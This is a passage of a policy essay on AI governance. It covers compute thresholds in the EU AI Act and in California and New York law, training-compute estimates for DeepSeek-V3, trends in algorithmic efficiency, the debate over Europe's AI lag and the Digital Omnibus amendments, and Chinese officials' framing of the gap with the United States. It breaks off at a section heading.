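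Nvidia's shares fell after DeepSeek released R1 but later recovered. According to Stanford HAI's timeline, Nvidia became the first public company worth $4 trillion in July 2025, less than six months after the fall. American private investment in AI grew by 160% that year, and by early 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $25 billion. Investors as a group had evidently rejected the pessimistic conclusion, though they could still be wrong.

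Cheap models don't necessarily reduce the demand for data centres. If the price of a task halves, revenue rises by half if customers buy three times as many tasks, but falls by a quarter if they buy only one and a half times as many. Open-weight models such as K3 also need hardware. Cheap open models are therefore a more direct threat to companies that sell access to closed models than to those that rent out computing power.

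Politicians had other reasons to support building data centres. The day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. At the April hearing, Babin praised it as private investment that would help the United States compete, Stevens complained that new tariffs would make it more expensive, and Fist asked for faster permits for power plants. Whether Stargate helps the United States stay ahead is a separate question from whether it makes money, since it could strengthen American AI and still ruin its investors, or make a good profit by running Chinese models.

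## Falling costs and rules based on training compute

Falling costs matter to regulators because several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. If developers need less computing each year to reach the same capability, such a law gradually stops covering the kind of models lawmakers were worried about. Some people conclude that such rules are pointless. Others want governments to use them soon, while only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models.

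### Where the legal lines are

A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a model is subject to extra legal duties. The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue in the same notice that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and lists test results, the number of users and access to tools among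 the possible grounds.

In the United States, President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26.

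### What it took to train DeepSeek-V3

A rule of thumb gives a model's training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 was built on, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

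6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Calculating it with all 671 billion parameters, rather than only those used for each token, would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and uses every parameter for every token, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat it on most tests. The EU's presumption of systemic risk therefore applies to the Llama model but not to the stronger V3, which would be covered only if the Commission designated it.

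The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek's V3 comes from the company's own technical report, which multiplies 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers the final training run, including a stage that taught V3 to handle longer documents and a brief round of post-training. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips that DeepSeek owned. It is a reasonable estimate of what another company would have paid to repeat the run if it already knew the method, but a poor estimate of what DeepSeek spent developing that method.

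DeepSeek's V3 was cheap mainly because its training took few operations. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $17 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), published the same month as V3, put the cost of such a run at tens of millions of euros, so the price DeepSeek paid for computing was low but not extraordinary. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend in efficiency.

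### Which cost is falling?

Compute thresholds depend on how much training compute a given capability requires, and researchers disagree about how fast that amount is falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that better methods cut it by a factor of about three a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the factor at about six. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a factor of 16 to 60 by looking at how little compute later models needed to match an earlier model's score.

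The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. The lowest is based on how well models up to 2023 predicted text, while the higher ones use benchmarks, which developers can train for. A company that is catching up can also copy published methods or distil a stronger model, and Scher's approach counts the savings as efficiency. His figures may be suitable for estimating how soon others can match a frontier model, but they probably overstate how fast the leaders' own methods improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, so small developers may benefit less than the averages suggest.

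The price per token includes the seller's margin and is weak evidence about training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price per token of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the cost of running whole benchmarks and found that it was falling by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year. The two measures can diverge because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the cost about threefold a year.

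In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the relative cost of completing a task depended heavily on the benchmark. CAISI compared the model with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was similar in both capability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's, a threefold difference in relative cost.

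The published token prices explain some of that spread. DeepSeek V4 cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. DeepSeek V4 would be 21% cheaper if both models read 1,000 tokens and wrote 20,000, but more than twice as expensive if both read 100,000 tokens and wrote 1,000. These prices alone could not make it 53% cheaper, so on that benchmark it must have used fewer tokens or reused a lot of stored input, for which DeepSeek charges very little. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failures.

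Seven months earlier, CAISI had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that American AI "dominates". The later result was less favourable to American models, though the benchmarks and the models had changed. Neither result is relevant to compute thresholds, because a model that is cheap to run can still be expensive to train.

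Meanwhile, frontier models are getting more expensive to train. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. Companies have used better methods to build more capable models, and have also spent more.

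### How long a capability stays above the line

If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute it needs falls to a threshold T after

log(C/T) / log(g) years

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The last column gives the time until a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's is enough to produce it.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Falls to 10^25 FLOP | Falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
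|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 15 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 10 months |

Even on the slowest estimate, then, a capability that once required more training compute than a law's fixed threshold can be reached with less within a few years. But the number of models above the threshold also grows, because companies keep making larger training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. It also projects that the number added each year will rise, which could strain regulators and burden developers whose models are far from the frontier.

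These two problems call for opposite corrections. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. They would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 to catch the same capability three years later, if the compute needed to reach it falls threefold a year. They would have to raise it to 6.4 × 10^26, more than 1,700 times the lower figure, to keep pace with the largest training runs, if those grow fourfold a year. Anyone who calls the threshold outdated therefore has to say whether it is meant to catch a dangerous capability or to pick out the leading developers.

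The Act's threshold seems intended mainly to cover the leading developers. Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". But the article also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, and these would justify lowering it if the aim were to catch models with a fixed level of capability.

### The case that thresholds are obsolete

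In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known argument against compute thresholds. She argued that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). DeepSeek-V3, released a few months after she made this argument, fits it well.

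California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a related reason when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm if training a model used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Newsom wrote that focusing on the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Because he thought the threshold covered too little and too much, moving it could not have met both objections.

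Training compute also leaves out several things that make a model more capable, such as distillation. Suppose one company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and another uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on the larger one's answers. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's skill, but it stays below both the European and the American thresholds. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

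Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Most people who adapt an open-weight model are therefore exempt. This protects small businesses, but it also exempts anyone who uses little compute to train the safeguards out of a powerful model.

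Developers can also use more compute when the model runs, by having it reason for longer or by keeping the best of many attempts. In an example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if it can try repeatedly. Neither the EU Act nor the revoked American order imposes any duties based on compute used this way.

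Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this threatens the whole approach of basing rules on training compute. But he also notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the gains can level off, so a GPT-4-level model might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in computing. Using a hundred times as much computing also makes each answer roughly a hundred times more expensive, which an attacker with one valuable target might accept but a company with millions of users would not. Ord sees no simple fix, because a law that counted the computing used to run a model would have to depend on what each user does with it.

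### What thresholds are still good for

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler concede much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the most detailed defence of compute thresholds, where they call thresholds "one tool among many". They want regulators to use a threshold as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and to decide by other means what to require of each model. Mistakes matter less in a first filter than in a final decision. If the filter wrongly selects a harmless model, for example, the developer loses some time on paperwork and tests.

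Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later, although both bills used a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One reason may be that SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A crude threshold does less harm when it triggers a duty to publish than when it triggers heavy liability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, describes thresholds as a standard way to decide who must comply with a rule, but also as imperfect proxies that favour whatever is easy to measure.

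Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer knows the approximate size of a training run before it starts, so a regulator could ask for safeguards in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours a mechanism for pausing AI development, relies on this advantage of measuring compute. It adds that tests for known dangers miss failures that nobody has thought of. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a high compute threshold keeps low-risk training runs from being caught and slowed, which should also appeal to opponents of regulation.

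A compute threshold can also rise with the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. That threshold would cover a fairly stable 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but the rule would not cover cheaper models below the threshold, even if they had the previous year's most dangerous capability.

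The most important reply, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), separates two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can reach any given level of capability, and the performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget.

Suppose a leader can train a model with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and efficiency triples every year. After 2.1 years, the follower can build a model that only the leader can build today. But by then the leader can use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would take 10^27 today. The leader still encounters any new danger first, so a threshold that covers only the leader gives a government its earliest warning.

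This is a good answer to the claim that thresholds have become useless, provided that capability keeps rising with training compute. If a smaller developer found a much better method and kept it secret, it could take the lead while staying below the threshold. The answer is also weak when the danger depends on a fixed level of capability. If a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen, how many people have that capability now matters more than who had it first.

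### What falling costs can justify

People can cite falling costs to argue for dropping rules on frontier developers altogether. If anyone will be able to build a capability in two years, the argument goes, a law that binds a few companies only delays the harm and puts those companies at a disadvantage. This assumes that a two-year delay is worth little, but governments could use the time to stock vaccines, for example. The argument is also much weaker against rules that guard against accidents, as is the similar argument about Chinese open-weight models.

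Falling costs can equally support regulating models by what they can do, which is closer to what a government cares about. But developers would have to train a model before anyone could classify it, and a saturated or leaked benchmark could put it in the wrong class. Heim and Koessler therefore see capability tests as a supplement to compute thresholds and call it "misguided" to debate which is better.

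In 2025, Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. The rules could apply, for example, to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. A company can't escape such a rule by training a smaller model or by relying on more computing when the model runs. But the rule would miss a small company with a dangerous model, which becomes more likely as costs fall.

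Tests based on training cost also cover less over time, because the dollar cost of a fixed capability falls faster than its training compute as chips get cheaper too. At DeepSeek-V3's price per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $170 million. If that price fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost less than $100 million within two years and would have fallen outside SB 1047, whose second condition was a cost above $100 million. Revenue tests can miss a startup with rich investors, such as Reflection AI, which may be able to afford a frontier training run while it has hardly any revenue.

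Supporters of restraint draw the opposite conclusion from the same trend and want governments to act before access spreads. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training runs above specific limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would have prohibited the training run for DeepSeek-V3.

A fixed ceiling weakens over time, as a fixed threshold does. If efficiency triples each year, then four years from now a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP at today's efficiency. An agreement would therefore have to lower its ceiling regularly or restrict research into better methods, and restrictions on research would be much harder to check. So this position assumes that states can agree on limits and enforce them within the few years available according to the table.

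### What lawmakers had done by late 2026

American states kept the 10^26 threshold and added revenue tests to it. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether the definitions should change. The federal government has had no general compute threshold since it dropped Biden's reporting order and the diffusion rule.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a threshold higher than 10^25 to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had quite different aims and has often warned of catastrophic risks, also supported revising the threshold.

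The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law, but it has moved slowly. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need if it wanted to rely less on compute. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although dozens of models would soon pass the threshold. The July amendments to the AI Act did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review, and in September *Beyond Training* still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force.

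Enforcement began before any revision. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over model developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

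The AI Act's scientific panel, which can alert the European Commission to risky models below the training-compute threshold, met in November. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control among the subjects discussed, but does not mention the threshold.

The EU also has to rely on what companies tell it. In an open letter, three civil society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office can demand a developer's records, but outsiders can make a rough check with the rule of thumb only if a company publishes the size of its model and training data. DeepSeek published both for V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither for their leading models.

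## European lag statistics and the simplification of the EU AI Act

The training-compute threshold is one part of a wider European dispute over whether the AI Act is holding the continent back. In a speech in September 2025, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, said that the United States had produced 40 "large foundation models" the year before, China 15 and the EU just three (Draghi 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). Foundation models are general models that developers adapt to many uses. Draghi also asked for a pause in the next stage of the AI Act, and the EU postponed that stage ten months later.

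An argument from Europe's lag to lighter rules needs three premises.

1. Europe is far behind the United States and China in AI.
2. European rules slow European developers so much that lighter ones would help them catch up.
3. Catching up is worth more than the protection the rules provide.

The statistics support only the first claim, though commentators often take the second for granted. For example, *America and Europe have taken different routes on trying to 'control AI'* (Cassidy, 2026) contrasts the two approaches to regulation under a headline that calls the results "stark".

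### Counting notable models

Draghi had already used a similar statistic in his 2024 report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, whose first priority was closing the innovation gap with the United States and China. Fraunhofer ISST's *Data sharing and AI competitiveness* quotes the report's statement that "Europe is lagging in the breakthrough digital technologies that will drive growth", followed by an estimate that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States. heise online's *Draghi competition report* gives more exact figures of 73% for the United States and 15% for China, leaving 12% for the rest of the world.

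The figures of 40, 15 and three come from the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which counts the models that Epoch AI lists as notable. Epoch AI's criteria include advancing the state of the art, historical significance and many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is "not a census", because people choose the models by hand.

Draghi's wording had already changed the statistic, because a notable model need not be a large foundation model. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) changed it further in *AI power play* by writing that the United States "has produced 40 AI foundation models", which presents one year's count as an all-time total.

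Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution based there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice. The rule is also a poor guide to where people did the work. Google produced 12 notable models in 2025, but Britain's total was one, even though Google's AI division, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

Counts from different editions are not comparable either, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. The 2026 edition lists 50 notable American models for 2025, more than the 40 previously reported for 2024, yet it also reports that releases fell in every major region. The revised American figure for 2024 must therefore be higher than 50. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of the same chapter, gives different counts for 2025, with 59 American and 35 Chinese models instead of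 50 and 30.

| What is counted | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models of 2024, 2025 edition | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Notable models of 2025, 2026 edition | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| All listed AI models, cumulative to 2025 | 1,618 | 849 | 666 |

The two European models of 2025 came from France and Britain, so the EU apparently had only one. The last row is from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's bulletin that reproduces data from Stanford and Epoch AI, and its European figure includes Central Asia. The United States leads Europe by 25 to 1 among the notable models of 2025 but by 2.4 to 1 in the wider count. The periods differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from the different rules for including models. Europe seems to build many models, but Epoch AI considers few of them notable.

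### Capability, use, money and chips

A count of models gives a minor model the same weight as one that sets records. Fudan University notes that the American count fell from 61 in 2023 to 40 in 2024, although the best American models improved a great deal over that period.

Europe's lag looks much smaller on Arena. According to Stanford HAI, the best model from the French company Mistral had 1,416 points in March 2026, eight fewer than DeepSeek's best model and 87 fewer than the leading American model. An 87-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model about 62% of the time. The best American model had 1,405 points in February 2025, so Mistral was less than 13 months behind on this measure. Tests of very difficult tasks might well show a longer lag, as they did for Chinese models.

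The number of models a region builds also doesn't show how much its companies use AI, because they can adopt models built elsewhere. Draghi cited a European Investment Bank finding that European companies were adopting advanced technologies at close to the American pace, though from a lower base. Only about 10% of European manufacturers used AI in 2024. Draghi considered industry-specific AI even more important than raw supercomputing, because European companies hold more than half of the world market for industrial automation.

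Investment figures put Europe far behind the United States but not behind China. McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe's AI adoption*, which uses Stanford's 2025 edition, puts investment from 2020 to 2024 at $300 billion in the United States, $62 billion in Europe and $58 billion in China. By this count, Europe received slightly more than China but had a fifth as many notable models in 2024. Stanford's investment figures miss much of what large Chinese companies and the Chinese state spend, so the comparison doesn't show that Europe wasted the money.

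*The usage paradox*, by the technology investor Prosus, estimates that Europe has about 16% of the world's data centres but less than 5% of its AI computing power. The lower figure is the relevant one for training large models, because many data centres hold few AI chips. But it is less certain, because it relies on Epoch AI's database, which covers only the chip clusters that researchers know about.

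### From the lag to the Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, wrote to the Commission's president to ask for a two-year pause in the AI Act, as *Draghi Urges AI Act Pause to Assess Risks* (2025) reports. They wanted time to prepare, and they wanted the rules simplified further. Nugent (2025), in *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*, described a growing movement to "stop the clock".

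Draghi's speech that September gave the movement a well-known supporter, but his request covered less than his statistic did. He wanted to pause the duties for high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive purposes such as running critical infrastructure. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had started to apply in August 2025, and Draghi said that guidelines and codes of practice had clarified them. The pause could make it easier for a hospital to buy AI, which might eventually increase demand for European models, but it would do little directly for a company trying to train one.

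The European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, a package of amendments to several digital laws with a separate proposal for the AI Act. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) cites Draghi's report for the fairly weak claim, about European rules in general, that "the accumulation of rules has sometimes had an adverse effect on competitiveness". The Commission also mentioned competitiveness in its proposal for the AI Act, but its specific reason for delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

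None of the 47 numbered reasons that open the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mentions a European lag or a count of models. The law attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to delays in standards and in setting up authorities. The lag helped advocates build political pressure for the amendments, but the EU justified them legally on other grounds.

The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It postpones them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Both delays are shorter than the two years the companies had requested.

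Legislators also rejected parts of the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards were available, but the law sets fixed dates. The proposal would have ended companies' duty to train their staff in AI, but the law keeps a weaker version. The law adds bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

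### Did regulation cause the lag?

The AI Act is too recent to have caused most of the lag. Draghi's report counted models from 2017 onwards, but the Act came into force in August 2024 and its rules for high-risk systems still do not apply. Investors might have held back earlier because they expected strict rules, but the Commission did not propose the Act until 2021.

Comparisons with other countries also give little support to the idea that the Act is the main cause of Europe's lag. Britain and Canada are outside the EU, and each had one notable model in 2025, the same as France. China had 30, although it has required security assessments of generative AI services since 2023. The British and Canadian numbers are too small to prove much, and China differs from the EU in many other ways. Still, anyone who considers the Act the main cause needs to explain why Britain and Canada did no better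 than France.

Older European rules are more plausible causes. Draghi cited research finding that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European companies compared with American ones. If data made up a tenth of the cost of building a model, this would add only 2% to the total. Uncertainty over which web data a company may use for training could do more harm by delaying projects. The comparison with Britain can't test this possibility, because Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

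Draghi's explanations go well beyond digital regulation. Martens Centre's *Is Draghi Right* (2025) reads his report as attributing Europe's slower growth mainly to weak investment in high technology. American companies received 61% of global funding for AI startups and Chinese companies 17%, according to ANSA (2024). Founders also move to where funding is available. The Next Web (2024) reports that nearly 30% of Europe's unicorns, which are startups worth more than $1 billion, moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States. This makes it hard to separate a shortage of capital from a loss of talent.

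Draghi also said that European industry paid more than twice as much for electricity as American industry, and that electricity made up as much as 40% of data centres' operating costs. Halving the price of electricity would cut those costs by up to a fifth. European electricity prices matter less for a company that can rent computing power abroad.

Some of these problems come partly from regulation. Startups face different company rules across 27 member states, and permits take half of the ten or more years needed to build a cross-border power line. Regulation in general could therefore be an important cause of the lag even if the AI Act is not. Fixing those problems would require changing company law and planning rules, which the delay to the high-risk duties does not change.

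### What companies say compliance costs

The Commission based its proposal partly on consultations with companies and other organisations. It received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025, which also covered cybersecurity and data policy, and 513 to a call for evidence that autumn. It also surveyed small and medium-sized companies, and 106 replied. Respondents chose to take part, and those with complaints had the most reason to. Their answers can reveal problems, but not how common those problems are or what they cost the average company.

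The German AI association's assessment of the amendments (KIBV, 2026) cites a 2025 interview study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Interviews can show in detail why a rule is hard to follow, but outsiders cannot check anonymous accounts. The high-risk duties were not yet in force, so companies could describe only the costs of preparing and the costs they expected later.

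The Commission estimated that its proposal to simplify the AI Act would save between about €297 million and €433 million. The upper figure is about 2% of the €20 billion that, according to Prosus, the EU plans to spend on large AI computing centres. The savings might matter to a small company with no legal department, but they could not close the gap in investment. The estimate covers only administrative costs, so it leaves out what companies might earn by launching products earlier and any harm from weaker safeguards.

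### The case for delay and the objections

The best argument for delay is that companies could not yet know exactly how to comply. The AI Act sets general requirements, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into steps a manufacturer can follow. A company that designed its tests before the standards existed might have to redo them. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, makes this case. In EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025), the small business association SMEunited asks for clear rules and suitable tools before its members have to start work on compliance.

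The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) adds that overlapping laws make companies document the same thing more than once. Removing this duplication could lower costs without weakening protection. The new law partly removes it for machinery makers by moving AI requirements into the existing machinery rules.

Missing standards would be a reason for delay even if the EU built most of the world's leading models. That reason ends once the standards are ready, so it can't justify removing a duty permanently.

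Critics object to both the process and the substance. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argues that the Commission presented substantive changes as technical ones and relied on one-sided estimates of savings. The Commission had decided against an impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives worth comparing. This reasoning is hard to accept for a 16-month delay, since a shorter delay was an obvious alternative. The Commission also changed the law well before it could study the effects, as its full evaluation of the Act is planned for 2029.

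I-Com's *Background doc Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that some organisations feared for fundamental rights, while others found the simplification too modest. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, European data protection authorities worried that new powers for the Commission's AI Office would interfere with independent supervision of the EU's own institutions. Legislators responded by leaving those institutions' AI systems under the existing data protection supervisor. The delay still harms people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly in the meantime, such as a job applicant whom a biased program rejects.

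### A lead to keep and a lag to close

American opponents of regulation argue that the US lead in AI is too small to leave time for new rules, while people in Europe argue that Europe is too far behind to keep its existing ones. Both arguments support lighter regulation, but the European one holds only if lighter rules have a larger effect. A rule that delays American developers by a few months could, at least in principle, lose them the lead, whereas Europe would have to develop AI considerably faster than the leaders for years to catch up.

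Suppose Europe is 12 months behind and advancing at the same pace as the United States. If lighter rules made European developers 10% faster, they would gain 1.2 months a year and need ten years to catch up. A 25% speedup would shorten that to four years. No published estimate suggests that postponing the high-risk duties would have an effect of that size.

The AI Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU. If compliance becomes cheaper, OpenAI benefits as well as Mistral, and companies with more products to sell might benefit more. The new law does extend simpler procedures to companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, which may help European startups. But lighter rules could increase the use of AI in Europe without changing the gap between European and American developers.

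### Public investment and sovereignty

The same lag has led others to call for more public spending. Draghi warned in his report that Europe might become "completely dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad", according to heise online. He supported both public investment and simpler rules. His proposals included more public supercomputing and an AI incubator similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* describes a wider European return to industrial policy, in which governments support chosen industries.

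Whether Europe's lag in AI is a reason to simplify the AI Act depends on what Europe lacks. If it lacks computing power, simpler compliance won't provide it. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* proposes special zones where companies could quickly get permits for computing centres, and a unified capital market to fund them. This proposal would loosen planning rules, rather than the AI Act, to get more infrastructure built.

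The EU's planned computing centres, called gigafactories, are large by European standards. Five of them with 100,000 chips each would hold 500,000 in total. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so if each new chip counted as one H100, the gigafactories would add about 3% to world capacity. Newer chips are more powerful, which would raise the share. But world capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and after one more year at that rate, 500,000 chips would be less than 1% of the total.

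Supporters of technological sovereignty (control over essential technology) can accept a small European share if the aim is to keep hospitals and governments running when a foreign supplier cuts them off. An open-weight model on European servers could provide some of that security, even if the model came from China. But it could contain backdoors, and it would not enable Europe to build the next model itself.

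## How Chinese officials and companies use the gap

Chinese leaders have also used their country's weaknesses in AI to argue for new policies, mainly for domestic chips, more computing power and wider use of AI. President Xi Jinping gave no figure for how far Chinese models trail American ones in his major statements to the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 and to a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese developers have been more specific, and DeepSeek has published an estimate of the gap in months.

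### The gaps Xi described

The Politburo, the party's top leadership, regularly holds study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi then gives a speech. It held one on AI on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. The state news agency Xinhua published a summary, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* gives in Chinese and English. Xi said China had made a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in AI but had "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies, and that it had to "face up to the gaps".

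He concluded that China should concentrate on high-end chips and basic software until it had a complete AI system under its own control. He also wanted China to coordinate the construction of computing infrastructure, use more AI in traditional industries, and work faster on laws and risk monitoring.

Xi meant gaps in science and technology, not in benchmark scores, and the summary never mentions the United States. His case for domestic chips therefore didn't depend on how close DeepSeek had come to American models. A Chinese company can match those models by training on Nvidia's chips even if China still can't make such chips itself.

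The argument depends on Chinese chipmakers improving quickly. Until they do, a developer that switches from Nvidia to Huawei may fall further behind in models. The Chinese government seems willing to accept falling somewhat further behind. *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the American Congress on China, describes official pressure on Chinese AI companies to use domestic hardware.

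State media used grander language after DeepSeek's success. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, Johanna Costigan describes a March 2025 article in the People's Daily, the party newspaper. The article referred to an AI "paradigm shift" that would redefine "the boundaries of human wisdom", but it used the same phrase for upgrading traditional industries.

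### Targets for adoption

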